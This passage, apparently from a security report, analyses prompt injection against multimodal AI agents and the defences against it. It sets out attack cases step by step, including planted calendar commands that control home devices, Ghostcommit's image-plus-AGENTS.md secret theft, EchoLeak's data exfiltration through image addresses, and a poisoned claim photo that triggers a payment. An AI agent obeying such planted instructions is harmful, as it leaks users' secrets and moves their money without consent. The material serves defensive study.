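The delay was meant to bypass a safeguard. Google did not let one agent start another, so a poisoned calendar entry could not call the home agent directly. But the central model could call it, and the calendar agent's output became part of that model's conversation. By the next turn, the command seemed to be part of the exchange with the user.

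The team described 14 threats, which also included reading abuse aloud, leaking emails and starting a video call, and rated 10 of them as high risk or worse. These ratings are the team's own judgement. The team also estimated that good defences would make the attacks unlikely, but it did not test any.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and used the time to speed up several protections. Users must now confirm sensitive actions, including device control, before Gemini takes them, and Google improved its checks on suspicious links and its classifier for planted instructions. Google says it tested the fixes by repeating the original prompts with many variations, but its statement includes no success rates. In the statement, Google also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the team had filmed the boiler, windows and lights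 responding.

### How much of this risk is multimodal?

The calendar attack used only plain text, and it did harm because the assistant could open a building's windows. If the insurer let a model open the gate of its inspection yard, a typed message in a booking form could be at least as dangerous as a sign held up to the camera, because most tested models follow typed instructions more readily than instructions in images.

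In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied whether notices posted in a simulated kitchen could mislead robots. The robots' software could not read signs, so the team added the words directly to the text that described the scene to the model, bypassing the camera. The robots could then be led to break a mug or put a knife in a microwave. The team regards its attack success rates as an upper limit because real text recognition makes mistakes. An attack on one robot also affected its teammates because a single model call chose actions for all of them. Using separate calls reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

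Cameras and microphones increase the number of possible attackers. Nassi's attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. With a drone, anyone whose roof it flies over can paint whatever they like there for the camera to see. If a device has no other text input, the camera may be an outsider's only way in. A home assistant that reads email already has several ways in, and a camera adds another.

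### Cameras were insecure before they fed models

The Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday devices with a network connection, had a poor security record long before vision-language models. In 2016 a program called Mirai spread through cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords. Many owners had never changed them, and some devices did not allow it. At its peak Mirai controlled roughly 600,000 devices, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic. That October, one such flood hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and for several hours many people in the United States and Europe could not reach services such as Twitter and Netflix. Most infected devices kept working normally, so their owners had little reason to notice. Manufacturers of cheap cameras often supplied no updates.

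A camera that feeds images to a model has the same security weaknesses as any other connected camera, and the existing remedies still work. For example, a unique password would have kept out Mirai, malware that logged in to devices with default passwords. But a password can't stop someone from misleading the model with a sign, because the camera is working correctly when it films the sign.

However, a break-in now has worse consequences. Someone who took over an ordinary security camera in 2016 could spy on a building or use the device to attack others. If a model now acts on the pictures, the intruder can also influence the model by replacing them. A replaced picture can show an empty yard, or carry an instruction in large, sharp letters at a perfect angle, so the limits in Ling's table no longer apply. It can also carry computed noise, which tends to fail when printed and filmed by a moving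 camera.

The attacks also spread differently. Mirai found victims automatically, as Nassi and colleagues note, while their attacker chooses a person in advance and can reach more people by sending more invitations. A paper sign affects only the machines that pass it, so a global outbreak through signs is unlikely, but one sign on a warehouse shelf could still affect all twenty robots that pass it.

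### Guidance for industrial plants

Mistakes do the most harm in operational technology, the computer systems that run pumps, turbines or production lines. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and its co-authors include the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and the Netherlands.

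CISA warns in particular that models of an industrial process can become less accurate over time and that AI can bypass safety procedures. Neither problem requires an attacker. Under the guidance's four principles, as Cyber Compliance Watch summarises them, operators should understand the risks that AI brings to industrial plants, consider carefully where to use it and how to protect the data, and set up governance with continuous testing and security audits. They should also build in safety practices such as human oversight, and include AI in their incident response plans.

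These principles also apply to cameras. Suppose a model reads a pressure gauge with a camera, and someone sticks a label beside the dial that makes the model misread it. If the model only reports to an operator who also has the sensor's own reading, the operator sees a discrepancy. If the model controls the valve, the label could cause a dangerous rise in pressure unless a separate relief valve opens at a fixed limit. Plants have used such valves since the age of steam, and the label cannot affect them because they respond only to pressure.

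## What can an attacker do once a model with access to company tools is misled?

The harm depends mostly on what the model's owner lets it do. The insurer's agent, for example, can approve payments. An attacker who misleads the agent turns it into what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. The attacker needs no password, and the company's logs show only actions the agent was allowed to take.

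### From a claim photo to a payment

Suppose a policyholder files a small claim for a dent, with a photo that includes a message to AI systems in pale lettering on a pale wall. The message is that inspectors have already approved every claim under this policy and that the agent should pay the full limit. An employee settles the claim by hand without noticing the lettering. A year later the policyholder reports a bigger dent, with photos taken from the same angle but without the lettering.

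| Step | Permission that makes it possible |
|---|---|
| The old photo enters the archive | Customers can add files to a store that the agent treats as company records |
| The agent searches for similar damage and gets the old photo | The agent can search past claims without a check on who supplied the files |
| The model reads the lettering and follows it | None: this depends on the model |
| The agent looks up the policy's limit | The agent can read policy records |
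| The agent approves a payment of that amount | The agent can pay without asking an employee |
| The agent tells the customer that the claim is settled | The agent can send messages, so no employee has to open the file |

The model is the only part of this chain that the insurer can't configure. For the newest models, the chance of success at that step may be a few percent. If n attackers try, each succeeds with probability p, and c is the most the agent can pay without approval, the expected loss is at most

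n × p × c

If an attacker makes 100 attempts, 2 percent succeed and each success takes the full $5,000 limit, the average loss is $10,000. Lowering the limit to $500 cuts that to $1,000. Making the model ten times harder to mislead would reduce the average loss by the same amount, but a single success could still cost $5,000.

### An instruction that waits in a code repository

Coding agents usually have broader permissions than the insurer's agent, because they read a developer's files, change code and run commands. In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack on these agents. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains how it works.

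The attacker sends the project a pull request, a proposed change to its code. It contains a harmless-looking PNG picture and an AGENTS.md file, where developers explain a project's conventions to coding agents. One convention in the file is to derive a "build constant" from the picture, which contains the real instruction. Accepting the pull request does no immediate damage. When the developer later asks for ordinary work, the agent follows the conventions and opens the picture. It then reads the file that holds the project's passwords and keys, and writes them into the code in disguised form. Once the developer publishes that code, the attacker can decode them.

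The attack used a picture to get past reviewers. According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, two AI code reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately flagged a version with the theft instruction in plain text. Splitting the instruction between a bland text file and a picture kept them from flagging it. "Nobody looks at images," the researchers wrote, as quoted in NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

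Whether the secrets leaked depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Claude Sonnet wrote them into the code when it ran inside Cursor or Google's Antigravity, but refused inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which refused with every model the team tested.

A model in a coding tool runs inside software that engineers call the harness. The harness selects which files the model receives, determines how much weight to give a project's conventions, adds standing instructions and carries out the model's requests. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) points out that the harness also holds the permissions and approval rules, so it becomes the security boundary whenever no person checks each step.

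Claude Code's refusals don't make it safe in general. In the same article, Elad Meged of Novee Security describes extracting secrets from the default setup that runs Claude Code automatically on code repositories, and finding a new hole each time Anthropic fixed one. In his account, a secret leaked through two decisions that were each reasonable on their own. One stage approved a command because it looked safe, and a later stage published the output by default.

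### The promptware kill chain

Ghostcommit, like most ordinary malware, needs several steps to succeed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses this resemblance to analyse attacks on language-model applications. It defines promptware as a text, image or sound input that makes an application's model carry out malicious activity with the application's permissions.

The term "kill chain" comes from the military, and the defence company Lockheed Martin applied it to computer break-ins in 2011. It describes a break-in as a series of steps the intruder has to complete, so defenders can look for a way to interrupt each one. Brodt and colleagues use seven stages and mark which of them occurred in 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026.

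| Stage | What happens in a promptware attack | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instruction gets into the model's input, for example through a web page or an email | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The instruction gets the model past its safety training or the operator's rules | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The instruction makes the model find out which files and tools it can reach | 1 |
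| Persistence | The instruction stays in a mailbox, a document store or the assistant's long-term memory | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders from a place the attacker controls | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The model leaks data, moves money, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

The names come from malware analysis, but some of the meanings change. Reconnaissance usually happens before a break-in, but here it happens afterwards, through the planted instruction inside the application. Privilege escalation normally means gaining an administrator's rights, but a language model has no administrator accounts, so Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking.

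An attacker can also keep control of a misled model or use it to spread the attack. In October 2024, a researcher stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to check a public GitHub page for new orders, which gave an outsider continuing control. Earlier that year, the Morris II worm made email assistants copy its text into outgoing messages, which the recipients' assistants then read.

Attackers can skip stages. For example, an instruction to approve an insurance claim may need no jailbreak, because approving claims is the agent's normal job. The table's categories are also loose. Its privilege escalation entry for the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot is only that Copilot automatically mixed outside emails with internal documents.

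Of the 36 cases, 22 reached at least four stages, and none reached more than five. None of the three cases from 2023 got past three stages. Some of the growth since then reflects new product features. For example, attackers couldn't plant anything in an assistant's memory before assistants had that feature. The growth also reflects what researchers chose to attack and publish, so it is weak evidence of how often criminals do the same.

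Only one of the 36 cases started with an image. In that October 2023 demonstration, hidden text in a picture changed GPT-4V's reply but had no other effect. ArtPrompt is also listed as multimodal, but it draws letters with typed characters, so its input is still text. No case used sound, although Brodt and colleagues cite laboratory work on it. The list also omits the 2025 attack in which Trail of Bits used a shrunken image to extract calendar data through Gemini CLI.

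In such attacks, the picture delivers the instruction to the model. Ghostcommit's picture also gives the attack persistence, because it stays in the repository until an agent opens it. At the last stage of an attack, an image can instead carry stolen data out.

### Data that leaves in an image's address

Many chat programs display pictures in a model's answer by loading them from a web address, which sends the full address to the server there. If a misled model writes private data into the address, whoever runs that server can read the data in its log, even if no picture exists. An address of 2,000 characters can hold about 300 words, or many account numbers. A text-only model can leak data this way too, because it only has to write the address.

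EchoLeak, registered as CVE-2025-32711, used this method against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. The security company Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain the attack step by step:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email. It reads like a request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions does not flag it.
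2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the email and puts sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removes outside links from answers, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's program loads the image immediately, without a click. A browser rule allows images only from approved domains, so the address points to a Microsoft Teams service that is on the list. That service fetches whatever address it receives, and passes the data to the attacker's server.

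The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would at most have noticed a broken image.

The last step resembles the SSRF attacks on inference servers. A list of permitted domains offers little protection if one of those domains will relay a request anywhere. Brodt and colleagues describe a simpler failure in ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. A domain on the approved list had expired, and an attacker could buy it for $5.

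Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US vulnerability database rated it at 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being weaponised to take data from an AI product in use. That appears to conflict with Brodt's table, which includes data theft from Bing Chat in June 2023. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that hid data from a user's inbox in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the user to click the link.

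Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the combination that makes such theft possible the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside. The insurer's agent has all three, because it reads strangers' photos, looks up policies and writes to customers. Removing any one would block the theft, but each is part of the agent's job.

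Blocking images in the employee's program does not always stop data from leaking. In ShadowLeak, which the *Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers, a crafted email contained instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive messages in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing them. The request came from ChatGPT's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might not see it.

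### An agent misled by a screenshot

A browser agent has some of the broadest permissions because it works in the accounts where its user is logged in. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* showed that faint light-blue text on a yellow background could carry instructions that a person would hardly notice. When a user took a screenshot of the page, the assistant followed the instructions using its browser tools.

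Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data on another, a rule known as the same-origin policy. This rule does not help when an agent moves between sites with the user's own rights. Text planted on one page could therefore lead the agent to act in the user's email or bank account.

Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet extracted the text from the screenshot and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question, but they could not inspect Comet's code. If they are right, the software converted the picture into text, the form of instruction that models follow most readily. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They published their demonstration without a success rate, only 20 days after reporting the problem to Perplexity.

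### Have criminals used any of this?

Ghostcommit, EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Comet attack are all demonstrations by researchers. Brodt and colleagues' list includes one loss of real money, $47,000 taken in November 2024 from Freysa, an AI-controlled cryptocurrency wallet. But Freysa was a public game that invited people to talk the agent out of its funds. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), a French-language post from May by the security company Darktrace, counts only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection.

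Google searched an archive of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month for hidden instructions to AI systems. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. The few that tried to steal data or delete files were crude, and Google found no sign that criminals were using researchers' published methods at scale. Malicious instructions increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not give the underlying counts.

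Some newer attempts target agents that can make payments. The security company Forcepoint found ten planted instructions on live sites, one of which contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the transfer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler found sites that push agents towards cryptocurrency payments. These findings are evidence of attackers' intent, but they don't establish that any agent made a payment.

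By July 2026 criminals could also buy tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes such tools on sale in closed forums from about $150 a month. Proofpoint was unsure whether agents would obey the instructions in some of the samples. It suspects that most criminals have had little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well.

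The strongest evidence, from October, is a real phishing campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda and covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The emails carried a malicious attachment for the employee and hidden text for the employee's AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was. It also gives a real-world example of an invoice email containing instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An insurer that pays garages by invoice could receive the same email.

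In the same month, Forever Security reported a planted AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out login tokens, and the company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. Forever Security could not establish how the file got there. It reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code, which had refused Ghostcommit.

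Attackers can also mislead an agent through its add-ons. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," said Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads research at OX Security. The company examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026 and found planted instructions or poisoned tool descriptions in 26 percent of the agent "skills" it had flagged as suspicious (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*). That figure covers only flagged skills, so it does not measure how common malicious skills are overall.

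All of these companies sell security products. None of the criminal cases they describe involved an instruction hidden in the pixels of a picture. The closest is a malicious advertisement in Proofpoint's collection, which had its instruction in an image's alt text, the written description that web pages attach to pictures. But Google's search matched phrases in the text of web pages, so it would have missed an instruction like Ghostcommit's.

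## Why does the cure for SQL injection not cure prompt injection?

Web developers once had a problem much like the message hidden in a claim photo. Text that a customer supplied as data could act as a command. They found a remedy that removes the problem completely wherever they use it, but it does not solve the problem for the insurer's model.

### A form field that becomes a command

Suppose the insurer's website has a box for looking up claims by policy number. The claims are in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL, and a careless developer builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor types:

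`SELECT * FROM claims WHERE policy = '[typed text]'`

The quotation marks show the database where the policy number starts and ends. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types an extra quotation mark to end the number early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. If the visitor then adds a condition that is true for every claim, the page lists all customers' claims.

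A parameterised query prevents it by leaving a gap in the command:

`SELECT * FROM claims WHERE policy = ?`

The database receives the command and the typed text separately, and can only compare the text with the stored policy numbers. If the text contains quotation marks and further commands, the database searches for a policy with that text as its number and finds none. The defence therefore doesn't need a filter to detect malicious visitors.

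In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, David C recalls how long the cure for SQL injection took to spread. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. After a decade of data leaks, better defaults made the attacks rare.

### A photo has no such gap

A request to a multimodal model can look like a parameterised query, with the developer's instructions in one field, the customer's question in another and the photo in a third. But the server joins all three into a single sequence, and nothing restricts the model to describing the photo the way a database is restricted to comparing a parameter's value. If the photo includes a command to pay the full limit, only the model's training keeps it from following that command.

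David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, builds his argument on this difference:

1. A database treats commands and values differently, so developers can enforce the boundary between them.
2. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far.
3. The model therefore has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Training, marking and detection try to add one to a technology that lacks it.
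4. The model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so developers should limit the harm it can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

The step from the second point to the third is the most open to challenge. A model that predicts tokens can learn to give the same answer whether or not a photo contains a command, and the newest models usually do, judging by their developers' published tests. Next-token prediction rules out a guarantee of this, but not a low failure rate. David C's wording allows for this, since he writes that the problem "may never be totally mitigated".

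A low rate protects less than it seems to when attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Against a parameterised query, the hundredth attempt is as hopeless as the first.

### The compiler that erased the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to the company's system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing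 records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the company and the customer, with no way to specify which it was using. Blocking certain file names would not have solved this, because customers had good reasons to write to other directories and the list of sensitive files kept growing. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

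Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses only that capability to write the debugging notes. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so can't pass one to the compiler.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the idea to AI with the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has permission to open the salary records, but the employee does not. The insurer's case is worse in one respect, because the claimant who put a message in the photo may not be the agent's user.

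Hardy could repair the compiler because its code used each authority at a known place. A model has no line of code where it acts on the photo's behalf, so a programmer has nowhere in the model to add a check. The programmer can add one in the software that carries out the model's requests.

### Can training teach a model whom to obey?

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that developers train a model to follow. In the version Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, the operator's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything a tool returns. Most of this training has used text.

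In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) tested whether the ranking also holds when requests arrive as pictures. They trained two small open models on 7,192 examples where the operator set a rule, such as "respond in exactly three paragraphs", and the user's request either fitted it or broke it. Some models received the requests as text, some as pictures of that text, and some as a mixture.

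The hardest useful test split a harmful request between a picture and its text. Before training, the smaller model complied 29 percent of the time, or 27 percent with a safety prompt. Training on text alone reduced this to 11.2 percent, and mixed training reduced it to 5.4 percent. The training had to include requests that broke the rule, because training on pictures whose requests never did left the rate at 22.6 percent.

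This helps the insurer less than one might expect from the numbers. The team trained the models to treat words in a picture as part of the user's request, but a claims handler needs the model to give the words in a claimant's photo less authority than the handler's own. The training pictures also showed clean black type on a plain background. In tests on websites, the larger model still completed 18 percent of harmful tasks, down from 26 percent.

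The failures also bear on the NCSC's argument, because a model can represent the boundary correctly and still violate it. In some cases, the model's written reasoning identified the conflict between the operator's rule and the request, but its answer broke the rule anyway.

### Can software mark pixels as data?

Spotlighting changes untrusted text so that a model can recognise it as data. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

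- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so a sentence looks like^this^one.
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which capable models can decode.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, datamarking reduced attack success in a summarising task from about 50 percent to 3 percent, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. The 1,000 test documents all contained variations of one simple attack, a command to reply with a single keyword.

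*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that spotlighting helped mainly by breaking the attacker's words into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to recognise them as a command. The benefit may not come from marking the text as untrusted, which is what the name implies.

None of the three versions works well on a photo. Delimiting adds little, since markers already surround the image. Datamarking needs spaces between words, so software would first have to find the lettering in the photo, and any pale writing it missed would stay unmarked. Encoding the photo by scrambling its pixels would hide the dent as well as the message. The insurer could extract the words and mark the transcript, but models follow transcribed commands more readily than the same words in a picture.

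Recording where the words came from is not enough to prevent prompt injection. The server has a record of which part of the sequence came from the photo, unless another program has turned the photo into text first. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) warns that text recognition can pass words to a model with no record of their origin.

Zhang and colleagues convert untrusted text into images, so that the image format itself marks the content as untrusted. This defence cannot help with claim photos, which are already images. Against three strong attack wordings in text, it left an attack success rate of 3.6 percent on each of three models. However, it lowered the share of programming tasks solved by 9 to 10 percentage points on two of three models. In these tasks, one misread character can spoil the answer.

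### Detectors and determined attackers

A detector scans content for planted instructions before the model acts. In the same comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the detector DataSentinel let 59 to 70 percent of attacks through. DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove commands, let through 13 to 32 percent, but models answered fewer questions correctly when it was used. The team had not tuned the attacks to either tool, but it had found their wording through automated attacks on models, which made them harder to block than a list of known phrases.

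In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept that a detector makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to deceive both the detector and the model. They argue that a detector cannot guarantee protection, because it is usually another model that can make mistakes.

The best evidence on how well such defences hold up is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which adapted attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. Against spotlighting, the success rate rose from about 1 percent to more than 95 percent. The attackers had a lot of computing power. The tests used text, so they don't give success rates for attacks through images.

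### Putting the boundary back outside the model

The alternative is to accept that a model may be misled and have ordinary software enforce the limits. Under a rule David C cites from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, when a model reads something, its privileges drop to those of whoever wrote it. An agent that has opened a claimant's photo could then do only what the claimant can do in the app, such as adding documents to the claim. It could not approve a payment, whatever the photo contained.

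Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the same principle, that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs:

- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results.
- **Plan then execute:** the model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no, and software combines the answers.
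- **Dual LLM:** one model plans and uses tools, while a second, without tools, reads untrusted content. The planner handles the second model's results as named variables and never reads them.
- **Code then execute:** the planner writes a complete program, which calls the tools and the second model.
- **Context minimisation:** software deletes the user's message before the model writes its final answer.

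CaMeL, developed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich in 2025, uses the fifth design. For the insurer, a planner that receives only the claims handler's request might write:

```
photo  = open_photo(claim)
damage = reader(photo, choices = [scratch, dent, crushed])
price  = price_list(damage)
send(price, to = address_in_policy)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs these lines and checks each action against access rules. A message in the photo might make the reader answer "crushed" for a scratched door, and the customer's quote would be too high. The message could not add a payment or change the address, because the program contains no payment and takes the address from the insurer's records.

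Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, reaches a similar result by labelling data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES at Microsoft. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for who may read it. When software combines data, the result takes the stricter label:

label(a combined with b) = label(a) ⊔ label(b)

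where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. One untrusted photo therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted, and a policy can block payments from an untrusted conversation. To keep the agent useful, FIDES stores untrusted content in variables that the planner does not read. It can also ask a second model for a restricted answer. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among three kinds of damage carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, which leaves an attacker no room to write a command.

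### The price in finished work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent using GPT-4o. With policies switched on, no attack violated them. The table shows how many legitimate tasks the agent still completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | No defence | Policies on an ordinary agent | FIDES with policies |
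|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four groups fell from 84 to 50 percent. FIDES recovered some of the completion lost under strict policies, and a stronger planning model, OpenAI's o1, recovered more. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reported lower completion for the FIDES policy in its own system, 33.2 percent, compared with 83.7 percent for the benchmark's built-in defence alone. A looser policy based on the origin of the data reached 62.5 percent.

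CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. In *AutoDojo* (2026), it completed between about 26 and 53 percent of tasks on five models, and fewer than 2 percent of attacks succeeded. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers also had to document every tool's output format first, because CaMeL's planner writes its program before any tool runs. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at the output.

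One drawback is the computing required. *CapLite* (2026) reports that, in tests on small models, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. The paper's own defence let through none and completed about the same share of tasks under attack, roughly 29 percent, with less than a fifth of the computing. Three less strict defences completed 35 to 41 percent but let through 214 to 676 attacks.

### Does it work on a screen?

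AgentDojo gives the agent text and structured data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL and FIDES on agents that read screenshots and click. This is much harder, because a planner that cannot look at the screen has to prepare for every window that might appear. The planner's programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. At each branch, a second model looks at the screen and checks a condition, such as whether a cookie banner is visible.

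According to the abstract, the isolated agents keep up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of the 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved, the CaMeL version solved 28 percent at the first attempt. A small open model lost much less. It solved 60 of 339 tasks on its own and 51 at the first attempt when a stronger model wrote the plans.

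Isolation kept new instructions out of the plan but did not stop an attack called branch steering. An attacker puts a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Computed changes to an advertisement's pixels had a similar effect. Both attacks got past added checks that compared the screenshot with the page's code or asked a second model.

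A rule can permit "send email" and forbid "make payment", but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and the same click might log in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out the rules that CaMeL and FIDES normally apply to data. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes the resulting weakness, in which an agent approves an action because its view of the screen is wrong. It proposes a check outside the agent that covers both the click target and the agent's stated reason for clicking. Wang and colleagues, who tested agents with forged system alerts, also found that a safety instruction reduced failures but left enough of them to require enforcement outside the model.

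The insurer is in an easier position than a company whose agent clicks through websites, because the insurer's agent can use named tools to look up a policy or approve a payment, and rules can apply to each tool. The second model could read a photo or a recording as well as text. CaMeL and FIDES do not depend on what kind of file that model reads, but their evaluations used neither photos nor recordings, so there is no measurement of how often a real claim photo would mislead that model into choosing the wrong damage category.

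These designs don't fit tasks in which the company wants the agent to act on what an outsider wrote. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depended on such data in 44 percent of the banking tasks but only 5 percent of the office tasks. A garage's invoice, for example, is supposed to trigger a payment and determine its amount. Software can check that the garage is a known partner and the amount is below a limit, and send invoices that fail either check to an employee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, so the insurer would need to send few enough invoices to review that someone can compare each one with the damaged car.

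## Which other security practices carry over from the web, cloud and IoT eras?

Compulsory session tokens (IMDSv2) and limits on outbound traffic still protect a model server because neither depends on what a picture shows. The same is true of most older practices that restrict where a program may connect or what an account may do, which work as well for a server that reads dashcam clips as for one that hosts a website. Defences that have to recognise bad content work much less well, because a claim photo can be harmless to every program except the model that reads it.

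### Decoders in isolation

Isolation protects a computer from bugs in programs that open untrusted files. After the Stagefright flaws, Google split Android's media software into several processes, each with fewer permissions. This method depends on the risky program needing very little access. A media decoder, for example, takes in a file and returns pixels or sound samples, so it needs no passwords, customer records or network connection.

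The insurer's server could hand each upload to a separate process that has none of these and runs under fixed memory and time limits. The server would then check that the returned pixels match the declared width and height. An overrun like the one in vLLM would give an attacker control of only that process, unless the attacker could also break out of it. A memory limit would also have stopped the 25 MB audio file from unpacking to 14.9 GB, and only that request would have failed.

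On Linux, a decoder process that the server creates by copying itself keeps the server's memory layout, so an address leaked by the server would still help someone attack the decoder. A decoder that starts as a fresh program gets new random addresses.

The extra copying costs little. For 32 video frames of 1280 × 720 pixels, the decoder returns

32 × 1280 × 720 × 3 bytes ≈ 88 MB

which takes about a hundredth of a second to copy at 10 GB per second. Decoding on a graphics processor is harder to isolate, because it relies on a driver that the model also uses.

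Isolation doesn't protect the model, because the pixels still include any message written on the door. Companies that don't need image input can avoid both problems. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecoms standards body, advises operators of text-only chatbots to block the model's unused image and speech functions. It also advises them to consider attacks through images, even if the product never asks users to upload one.

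### Patching within half a day

Patching assumes that an operator can test and install a fix before attackers use the flaw. The attack on the LMDeploy decoy server came about 12.5 hours after the advisory appeared. A company that installs updates once a week would have been in time only if its weekly slot happened to fall within those hours:

12.5 / 168 ≈ 7%

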